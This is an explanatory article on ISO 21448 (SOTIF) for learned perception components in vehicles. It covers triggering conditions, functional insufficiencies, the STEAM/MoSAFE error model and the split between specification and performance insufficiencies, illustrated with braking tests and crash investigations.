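# Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions under ISO 21448 for learned components

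## Hazards that arise without a fault, and what learned perception adds

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is an international standard on hazards that a road vehicle creates when none of its parts has broken. For example, a camera-based automatic emergency braking system uses software to search images for obstacles and applies the brakes when a collision is close. Even with a clean lens, a working processor and no programming errors, the system can brake for a road sign that it misclassifies as a vehicle, or fail to brake for a pedestrian it does not detect.

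In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 cars at night, driving each at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. They varied the mannequin's clothing, the street lighting and the headlight beam. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the mannequin wore retroreflective strips, which are meant to help drivers recognise a person walking. With the mannequin in black on an unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 68% on high beam and 30% on low beam, while the Honda slowed by 40% on high beam and did not slow on low beam. Each car kept the same parts while the clothing and lighting changed, so a broken part is unlikely to explain the pattern. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient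 or the detection algorithms too brittle for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night, but they do not determine the cause.

Drivers have also reported the opposite error, braking when nothing is in the way. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, counts 106 complaints about Honda Insight and Passport cars that braked hard with no apparent obstruction ahead. Honda knew of 412 reports that might concern the same problem, and suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limitations. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. These are allegations, and NHTSA had not established a cause when it widened the investigation in January 2025. If the dealers who called the braking normal were right, the cars were working as built, and replacing a part would not have prevented it.

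### Faults, and a function taken to be safe

The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction can start with a random hardware failure, such as a photodetector losing sensitivity, or with a systematic failure, a design or software mistake that recurs whenever the same circumstances do.

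Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin by asking what could happen on the road if a function malfunctioned. They rate each hazardous event by how serious the injuries could be (severity), how often the vehicle is in the situation (exposure), and how well people could still avert the harm (controllability). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). If the combined risk is low enough, the event is instead rated "QM", for quality management, and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements beyond ordinary good practice. For events rated A to D, engineers set safety goals, refine them into hardware and software requirements, and check each refinement against the goal or requirement it came from.

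A malfunction is a departure from the intended function, so the analysis takes that function as given and looks for ways the built system could depart from it. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) says that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The part of ISO 26262 on system development (ISO, 2018) likewise leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a fault-free system does its job. This assumption causes little trouble for a brake light. Its intended function is to light up when the driver presses the pedal, and an engineer can judge from that description whether it is safe. "Brake for pedestrians" is harder to judge, because a fault-free system may do it by day and fail on a dark road.

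ISO 21448 covers the hazards that this premise leaves out. It concerns the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical capability. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for proper situational awareness, especially emergency braking and similar interventions, and driving automation at levels 1 to 5 on the scale of the engineering society SAE. At level 1 the system helps with steering or speed, at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road, and at level 5 it drives everywhere without help. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city.

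ISO draws the outer boundary with a list of exclusions:

- faults that ISO 26262 covers;
- cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434;
- harm that comes directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam;
- electric shock, fire and similar hazards, unless the intended function itself causes them;
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, or "feature abuse".

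Airbags and stability control also fall outside, since manufacturers already have trusted ways of testing them.

The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but separates the two because they call for different countermeasures. Engineers can fix a programming error, whereas a camera that cannot resolve a dark figure at 60 metres may require another sensor, a lower permitted speed or a handover to the driver. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as fog or a dirty radar cover under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either, depending on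 the safety analysis.

### How a detector learns, and what it outputs

The functions in the scope of ISO 21448 depend on perception, and developers now commonly build perception with neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, its weights, often many millions of them. To make a pedestrian detector, a developer collects camera images, and human annotators draw a box around every pedestrian, car and cyclist and label each box. A training program then runs the network on an image, compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes, and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the disagreement. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the step over the whole collection many times. In symbols, training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small:

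(1/N) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i ), summed over i = 1 … N

Here x_i is one of the N training images, y_i the annotators' boxes for it, f_θ(x_i) the network's output and ℓ the loss. The sum includes only these N images, so the network's output on any other image depends on how well the weights generalise.

The car's camera typically delivers tens of frames per second. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and size in the image, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later software discards the boxes that score below a threshold, links the rest from frame to frame into tracks, and passes the tracks to the part of the system that decides whether to brake. The detector can therefore often miss an object in a single frame without causing harm, but missing it for a second can be fatal.

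In the braking example, lowering the threshold makes the system keep more pedestrians with weak scores, but also more road signs that scored weakly as vehicles. Raising it discards more of both. As long as some real obstacles score lower than some false ones, no setting eliminates both missed obstacles and false detections.

Nobody writes down the correct output for every frame, partly because there are too many possible inputs. The number of possible one-megapixel colour images, with the usual 256 brightness steps per colour, is about seven million digits long. A short rule can cover any number of cases, as the rule for the brake light does, but there is no such rule for images. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cite evidence that people understand such categories only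 partly through rules, and partly through examples. A requirement like "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is easy to write, but it leaves readers to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a child in a costume, someone pushing a bicycle, or a figure half hidden by a van.

Developers use learning because of this difficulty, and the training data then partly replace a specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the data as an imprecise, implicit specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue more firmly that a training set is not an adequate substitute. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare on the road and therefore in the sample. The network may also learn incidental details of the training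 images, and the streets may change after the developer has collected them.

Many of the methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to a component that lacks a specification. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends for software would still apply to a learned component, counting highly recommended methods double. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group applied, even on the generous assumption that engineers could read and understand the software. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods applied, but only 26% of the verification methods did. The scores rest on the two researchers' own judgements, but a method that checks software against its specification clearly needs a specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*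 (2021) draws the same conclusion from the wider literature, that engineers cannot fully verify perception because they cannot fully specify it.

A missed pedestrian is hard to describe as a departure from the intended function because the developer never specified that function image by image. ISO 21448 covers the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, and a later document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds causes specific to AI components.

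### Where the function must work, and how safe is safe enough

In ISO 21448, an element is a hardware or software part of the system, such as a camera or a detector. The standard's sense-plan-act model sorts elements by role. Sensing elements build a picture of the surroundings, planning elements choose what the vehicle should do, and acting elements carry it out through the brakes, steering and motor. A learned pedestrian detector is a sensing element, so its errors affect the vehicle's motion only through the planning and acting elements that follow it.

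A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and everyone present. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, a scenario would be the approach at 40 km/h on a dark road as a figure in black steps out. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is specified to work. For example, a motorway function might have an ODD of divided roads with clear lane markings, in dry weather, below 130 km/h. A system can be safe inside its ODD and dangerous just outside it, so something or someone has to detect when conditions reach the ODD's limits.

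No vehicle is free of risk, so developers must decide when the remaining risk is low enough. ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion and a validation target for this decision. The acceptance criterion expresses the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, for example no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, which a developer might derive from traffic statistics. The validation target is a value that the developer reaches in tests to argue that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

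The validation target generally differs from the acceptance criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one unwarranted emergency braking per million kilometres. A test drive of one million kilometres without such an event would be weak evidence that a system meets the criterion, because a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of passing, and a slightly worse system has nearly the same chance. Three million kilometres without an event would exclude any rate above the limit with about 95% confidence, if the events occur independently at a constant rate and the test roads resemble those of later use. The validation target would then be three million kilometres.

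Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, apply these terms to a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. Learned perception helps to check whether the car is inside the ODD. If it wrongly places the car inside the ODD, the function switches on where the driver still needs to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM because the driver of a level 2 car remains responsible for control. The SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, avert. For such a hazard, the remaining risk must be assessed against the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues did not measure this risk but assumed for their example that it exceeds the criterion. Even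 without that assumption, they are right to warn developers that a QM rating determines how much rigour ISO 26262 requires against faults, not whether a fault-free component is good enough.

### Editions of the standard

ISO first issued the text in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary form of standard. It focused mainly on emergency interventions and automation of levels 1 and 2, but could also be applied to higher levels, though these might need additional measures. The PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used the term "triggering events" for what the current text calls triggering conditions, the circumstances in a scenario that reveal an insufficiency. The older term fitted badly because the PAS defined an event as something that happens at one place and one point in time, whereas darkness or a wet road persists, and several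 conditions can build up gradually.

The full standard replaced the PAS in June 2022. ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added a clause on the period after customers start using the function. Both versions include the example of a braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, but only the 2022 version distinguishes the circumstance that led to the mistake from the system weakness it exposed.

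Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body. Study of a working draft, an early stage at which experts are still preparing the text, began on 3 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The 2022 edition remains in force as of December 2026. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, and comments on a working draft of its vocabulary closed in March 2026. Under the scopes listed for the two drafts, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262) would still cover malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO 21448 would still cover functional insufficiencies.

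## The chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448 describes how a chain of causes can lead to a hazard without a fault. A triggering condition on the road activates a functional insufficiency in the system, an element produces a wrong output, and the vehicle behaves hazardously. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who is nearby and whether someone can still prevent it.

### From a road sign to an injury

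In the earlier example, a braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Here it might be a large sign on a bend that stands straight ahead of the car until the road turns. The sign activates a functional insufficiency, the detector's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles. The detector then reports a vehicle that does not exist, which is its output insufficiency. The planning software acts on the report, and the car brakes hard on an open motorway. This hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm, because a vehicle behind could run into the car.

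The hazard injures nobody on an empty road. If a van is following ten metres behind, the hazard and the van together make a hazardous event. If the van's driver cannot stop in time, the result is harm, which in the standard means injury to people, not damage to property. ISO counts the close van and the driver's inability to stop as contributing factors, and only the hazard as the source of the harm.

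A functional insufficiency persists even when no triggering condition is present. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. The radar has this limit on every journey, but the system works as intended until a slower vehicle appears in its lane on a curve. The radar then detects that vehicle late.

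An event that completes one chain can be the triggering condition of another. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe an automated vehicle behind a truck that carries plates of ice. The vehicle's sensors can only partly observe the truck's load, so the vehicle does not increase its distance. The ice on the truck is the triggering condition, the unadjusted distance is the hazardous behaviour, and a falling plate completes the hazardous event. If the vehicle's designers have specified its evasive manoeuvre badly, the falling plate can also be the triggering condition of a second chain, in which the vehicle swerves dangerously or endangers a car in the next lane.

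Keeping the same distance is an omission, and Putze and colleagues stress that omissions are an important share of hazardous behaviours. They also do not call the collision a hazard. Emergency braking can help until the moment of impact, and an analysis that began with the collision would miss that opportunity.

Researchers differ on whether a triggering condition must lie outside the vehicle. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a definition that requires an external condition. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) also suggests locating triggering conditions in the vehicle's environment, because they are parts of a scenario. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, report an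 internal triggering condition in which an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, and the driving software then missed objects.

ISO's definitions allow for internal conditions, since a scene can include the state of the vehicle, such as its tyre pressure. On the road, however, an internal condition often has an external cause. Fu and colleagues mention a busy junction, where the computer may reach its limits because there are so many road users. In the standard's terms, the crowd would be the triggering condition and the limited computing power would be the performance insufficiency.

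### Insufficiencies of the vehicle and of its elements

An insufficiency at the vehicle level leads directly to hazardous behaviour. For example, if the specification of an adaptive cruise control is incomplete about following distance, the car may follow too closely even though every sensor and algorithm works as designed. An insufficiency of an element first produces an output insufficiency, which contributes to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with the output insufficiencies of other elements.

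An outsider can often observe an output insufficiency without knowing its cause. Fu and colleagues watched 32 public videos of road tests, covering just over ten hours of driving by systems from nine brands, and compared the street with the car's own display of its surroundings. They found output insufficiencies in 71 scenarios and judged 62 of these (87%) safety-critical, because a collision or dangerous situation could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other people had behaved differently. The percentage is a poor guide to ordinary driving because it rests on judgements about hypothetical outcomes and the videos were selected for publication.

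Their classification is more useful. It lists 16 types of output insufficiency, including missed objects, ghost objects, wrongly predicted movements, unsafe planned paths and misjudged weather. Some types cause harm only through other elements. For example, a system that misjudges the weather may keep relying on a camera in light the camera cannot handle.

ISO 21448 calls an element's insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it, and multiple-point if it does so only in combination with insufficiencies of other elements. Which term applies depends on the architecture. If the planner brakes whenever the camera's detector reports a vehicle, the detector's tendency to mistake signs for vehicles is a single-point insufficiency. If the planner also requires a radar echo from the same place, that insufficiency becomes multiple-point,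 even though the detector is unchanged. The car then brakes wrongly only where the radar also returns a misleading echo, perhaps because the sign is metal and reflects strongly.

The benefit of a second element depends on whether the same conditions cause both to fail. Fu and colleagues exposed three driving programs, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, to identical simulated traffic. Apollo, the most capable, missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto missed 4, and openpilot, which is designed for motorways, missed 17. Yet in one run Apollo detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto tracked the cyclist from the time they reached the junction. A vehicle that compared the two outputs would have had an earlier warning.

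### Misuse and the inattentive driver

Misuse means using a system in a way that its manufacturer did not intend. Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, so ISO 21448 treats it as a potential triggering condition. For example, a motorway function used in a town may fail to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not contribute to the hazardous behaviour, but it makes that behaviour harder to control or the resulting accident more severe. For example, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 2 car cannot correct a steering error, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt may be more badly injured in a crash.

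The chain can also end in an outcome other than hazardous behaviour, when the system is unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse such as driver inattention. ISO gives the example of a level 2 motorway assistant that monitors the driver with a camera. Under triggering condition 1, an insufficiency in the sensing element makes the car follow an incorrect trajectory. Under triggering condition 2, an insufficiency in the driver-monitoring camera makes the system unable to detect an inattentive driver.

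Suppose condition 1 is a low sun that washes out the lane markings, and condition 2 is sunglasses that hide the driver's eyes from the monitoring camera. Harm then requires both conditions and a driver who isn't watching the road. An attentive driver could correct the steering, and if the camera could detect the driver's eyes, the system could prompt an inattentive driver to look up.

Harm requires both insufficiencies, but each is single-point under the standard's definitions, because the wrong trajectory comes from the sensing element alone and the failure to detect inattention comes from the camera alone. An engineer cannot simply multiply the probabilities of the two triggering conditions, because drivers tend to put on sunglasses when the sun is low.

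In two crashes in 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system, failed to stop for stationary vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (2026), concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, which killed three people. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the infotainment display just before an impact at 74 mph (119 km/h), according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the driver in Philadelphia.

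ArcaMax reported that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered just before impact, and that a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found no equipment failures. Under ISO 21448, the lack of braking was the hazardous behaviour, and the drivers' failure to watch the road was indirect misuse. The driver monitoring did not make up for the drivers' inattention. According to CBT News, the agency said that Ford's system does not effectively address distraction.

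### When a limitation counts as an insufficiency

Every camera has a limited range, and every detector misses some objects. Such a limitation is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to the inability to deal with misuse. A detector's failure to see bicycles parked behind a fence, for instance, may never contribute to either. Until someone establishes that contribution, the limitation is a potential functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Similarly, rain is a potential triggering condition until someone shows that it can initiate a dangerous reaction.

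Showing this can take a large amount of data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) treated rain and long distance as potential triggering conditions for a learned component that detects cars in lidar data. The component discarded its most uncertain detections to keep the average share of wrong detections among the rest below a limit. They chose the uncertainty cut-off using data from clear weather or short distances, then tested whether the limit still held in rain or at long distances.

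When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent observation, some tests in rain and at long distance showed that the limit no longer held. But frames from one drive resemble each other. Counting whole recorded sequences instead, they found that neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that any target limit held, and no test showed a violation. A clear result would still have concerned only the detector. To drop the word "potential", an analyst would also have to show that the wrong detections can make a vehicle brake or steer dangerously.

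### Are the definitions circular?

An insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it, and a triggering condition is what activates an insufficiency. If engineers can recognise each only through the other, it is unclear how they could find either.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if running it exposes a "functional gap" that violates a safety constraint. Formally, this means that g(AS(t)) < 0 at some time t during the run, where AS is the autonomous system and a negative g means a violation. One failed run establishes both the triggering condition and the gap, but it does not show which feature of the scenario and which limitation of the system led to the violation.

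Putze and colleagues found a circularity in how ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour". The standard uses the term frequently, but neither it nor ISO 26262 defines it. In the figures of ISO 21448, an activated insufficiency causes hazardous behaviour, which may lead to a hazard, but the definitions of insufficiency and hazard both refer to hazardous behaviour. To remove the circularity, Putze and colleagues start from harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, then use these definitions to define triggering condition and functional insufficiency.

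This order also answers the logical part of the objection. ISO's definition of a triggering condition refers to a scenario, a system reaction and hazardous behaviour, and mentions the insufficiency only in a note. One can therefore define triggering conditions without referring to insufficiencies, and then use them to define insufficiencies.

The remaining problem is how to separate a triggering condition from a functional insufficiency when both are identified from the same hazardous behaviour. Doctors face a similar problem with allergies, because pollen is an allergen only for people who react to it, and doctors recognise the allergy by that reaction. They can separate the substance's role from the patient's by exposing one patient to several substances, or several patients to one substance. Kidd and Spivey's night tests allow both comparisons. The changes of clothing and lighting show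 which conditions matter to each car, and the Subaru's much lower collision rate under the same conditions shows that darkness and clothing alone do not explain the other two cars' failures.

This reply works best for hardware. A laboratory can measure a radar's field of view in degrees without a curve or a slower vehicle. Most weaknesses of a neural network have no comparable measurement, and engineers usually discover them from the network's errors on some class of images. Saying that a network "detects people in dark clothing poorly" then largely repeats the triggering condition without identifying a separate property of the network.

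### Combined conditions and chance

Several conditions can act together to trigger hazardous behaviour. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguishes between the presence or absence of something in the environment, its behaviour, and its interaction with other things. For a detector, the triggering condition is usually a combination. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself as well as whatever makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For example, a detector's confidence score for a pedestrian may drop a little as dusk falls, again as rain begins, and again as spray settles on the windscreen, until it falls below the threshold.

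Whether a triggering condition activates an insufficiency is also probabilistic. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, but "a pedestrian in black on an unlit road" describes many images that differ in posture, background and camera noise. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore model the sensor and detector together with a probability distribution over the distance they report, given the conditions, and propose estimating it from tests.

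Putze and colleagues apply probabilities to the whole chain. With T for a triggering condition, B for a hazardous behaviour, E for a hazardous event and H for a harm, they derive the bound

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

The sum has one term for each combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event that can lead to the harm. Suppose a car meets a confusing road sign on one trip in 1,000 and brakes for it 2% of those times. Another vehicle is close behind in 25% of the braking cases, and an injury follows in 10% of these. Multiplying the four numbers gives one injury in two million trips.

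The ice plates contribute two terms because they can injure the vehicle's passengers through either chain. Every factor can depend on the vehicle, even P(T), because a car that takes motorways more often will also be behind trucks more often. The bound also assumes that the analysts have identified every combination that can cause the harm.

### STEAM and errors that persist

A single missed frame is usually harmless, so safety depends on the series of misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to specify which series are dangerous, so they extend the standard's chain with STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model.

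At the element level, STEAM adds the hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for example all those in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time. Similarly, a hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of dangerous deviations in the vehicle's behaviour, such as interruptions of braking beyond a certain length.

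STEAM also classifies the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. An obstacle in the lane affects both. The obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, while a slippery road makes a late stop more dangerous without changing the image. A triggering condition must affect the input, but not every condition that does so is a triggering condition. For example, the obstacle's colour may have nothing to do with a particular failure to detect it.

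The accompanying method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector's errors. In the worked case, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a vehicle that stands 117.5 metres ahead. The car should stop 5 metres behind it, which requires a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 · (d − 5))

where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the stopped vehicle, in metres. At the start this gives a gentle 1 m/s², and the car stops after 15 seconds. If errors interrupt the braking, the model assumes that the car accelerates at 1 m/s², up to its initial speed. When braking resumes, the formula demands a stronger deceleration. The car collides only if full braking, at 8 m/s², can no longer stop it in time.

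The shortest interruption that can lead to contact lasts 1.97 seconds, and it is most dangerous late in the approach. Suppose that the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s about 8 metres from the stopped vehicle. If it then accelerates for 1.97 seconds, it covers about 7 metres and reaches 4.5 m/s. It needs the remaining 1.3 metres to stop, even at full braking. Longer interruptions allow more severe crashes, on a scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries):

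| Total interruption of braking | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| more than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The values in the table are worst cases. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the wrong moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that the worst single interruption is always worse than several shorter ones with the same total length, so the table covers any pattern of interrupted braking.

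The braking interruptions can then be related to missed detections. The model divides the approach into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, and a collision is possible only if braking fails in at least 19 of them. The planner fails to brake when the tracker reports no obstacle. The tracker keeps an object for several frames after the detector has lost it, so it can bridge some misses but never adds any. Fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150 therefore cannot cause a collision, whatever their order, if the distance and speed estimates are otherwise perfect and the system reacts without delay.

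Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked this reasoning with a complete driving software stack in a detailed simulator. After they added reaction times to the model and adjusted its parameters to the software, the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, they removed the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the most dangerous moment, and ran each length 100 times. No run with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17% of those with 24 and all of those with 27 did.

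The model's limit was lower mainly because its assumed acceleration was stronger than the simulated car's. Based on the simulation, Czarnecki and Kuwajima require the detector's developers to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the time the car normally takes to stop. However, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so the model's limit of 16 is the more cautious choice.

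Developers can test a learned component against such a requirement without knowing why it misses an object. For this reason, Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that safety assurance needs the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 asks developers to identify. A miss may result from the background or from a pattern of noise that nobody can describe in words. Proving the cause might require a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, and that image may be impossible to produce. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the operating conditions into classes, for example by vehicle type, pose, road layout and weather, and estimating how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in each.

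With this approach, an average over a class can hide a rare combination of conditions in which the detector nearly always fails, and developers cannot work out what to repair from a failure rate alone. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the cause can help correct an insufficiency and strengthen a safety case, and they would use lists of known triggering conditions to choose the classes and the test data.

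MoSAFE also depends on interfaces that people can interpret. The analysis traces the braking back through the planner and the tracker, and stops at the detector's output. In a system made mainly of neural networks, the parts may exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Engineers can count missed vehicles in a detector's output, but they have no comparable way to specify which errors in those numbers would be dangerous.

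## Specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into specification insufficiencies, which lie in what the developers asked of a system, and performance insufficiencies, which lie in what the system is able to do. The two call for different repairs. For example, replacing a camera that has too short a range does not correct a bad rule for following distance.

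### The definitions and their notes

ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete" and a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability". In both definitions, the insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse, when one or more triggering conditions activate it.

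*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises specification insufficiency as incomplete requirements and performance insufficiency as technical limitations. However, the word "possibly" in ISO's definition of specification insufficiency also allows for a specification that is complete but wrong. For example, a rule for following distance could cover every speed and road surface and still prescribe too short a distance.

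The definition of performance insufficiency concerns a limit of capability and does not mention requirements. A camera that can detect pedestrians up to 60 metres away has the same limit whether its developer asked for 50 metres or 80. If that limit contributes to hazardous behaviour, the camera has a performance insufficiency, even if it passed every acceptance test. ISO's notes describe the intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. A system can therefore behave as intended and still surprise a driver who expected more.

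ISO's examples of technical limits are low computing performance, a short perception range and weak actuation, such as brakes that cannot slow the car quickly enough. Koopman and Widen point out that some limits come with any sensor that observes the outside world. Some radar pulses return no echo, some objects block others from view, and noise makes every measurement uncertain.

Many organisations reserve "specification" for one document and keep other requirements elsewhere, for example in a database. Engineers derive these requirements from the specification, from assumptions about other systems or elements, and from safety analyses. ISO also counts insufficiencies in these requirements as insufficiencies of specification.

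Either kind of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. For example, a manufacturer may know a radar's range from the supplier's data sheet but learn only from customers that the cruise control follows too closely.

The standard is less consistent about where each kind can occur. Its scope mentions specification insufficiencies for the whole vehicle and for its electronic elements, but performance insufficiencies only for the elements. A note to the definition of functional insufficiency allows both kinds at both levels. Another note extends performance insufficiencies to relevant parts that are not electronic. The windscreen in front of a camera would be such a part, since its optical properties affect the image.

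### A following distance, a road sign and a sensor's range

ISO's first example of a specification insufficiency is an adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of headway, the distance to the vehicle in front. If the rule is to stay 30 metres behind, the car takes 2.2 seconds to cover that distance at 50 km/h but only 0.8 seconds at 130 km/h, which leaves little time to respond if the vehicle in front brakes. Replacing the fixed distance with a two-second gap would correct the problem without new hardware.

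In another of ISO's examples, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it appropriately. The omission also limits the system's ability, because developers are unlikely to have collected pictures of a sign they did not list, and a network that has never trained on such pictures will probably not recognise it.

When a braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, ISO calls the problem a performance insufficiency rather than a specification insufficiency. It is clear that the system should not brake for a road sign, even without a full list of road signs.

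A short sensor range is a performance insufficiency, but a weak requirement often accompanies it. Suppose a motorway function must stop for stationary vehicles. The distance it needs is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 91 metres from 100 km/h and 148 metres from 130 km/h. An engineer who assumes a top speed of 100 km/h might derive a required detection range of 100 metres. A sensor with a range of 110 metres meets this requirement comfortably, but at 130 km/h it detects the stationary vehicle 38 metres too late. The requirement to stop was sound. The requirement that the engineer derived from it was too weak, and the sensor's range is too short for the speed.

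### A test with two questions

The definitions suggest two questions that an analyst can ask about one component and one hazard at a time:

- **Requirements:** Would a component that met every written requirement still contribute to the hazard?
- **Capability:** Does the actual component lack the capability that the situation demands?

A yes to the requirements question indicates a specification insufficiency, and a yes to the capability question indicates a performance insufficiency. Neither answer determines the other, so four combinations are possible.

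| Would a component that met every requirement still contribute? | Does the actual component lack the capability? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Specification insufficiency | A cruise control keeps exactly 30 metres at 130 km/h, as required |
| No | Yes | Performance insufficiency | A sensor must detect vehicles at 150 metres in any weather, but reaches only 90 metres in heavy rain |
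| Yes | Yes | Both | A sensor must reach 100 metres and reaches 110, but the car needs 148 |
| No | No | Neither: look for a fault or at another component | A loose cable interrupts a camera that normally sees far enough |

The uncommon road sign also belongs in the row for both specification and performance insufficiencies. ISO lists it only under specification, presumably because the sign's absence from the specification explains why the system can't handle it.

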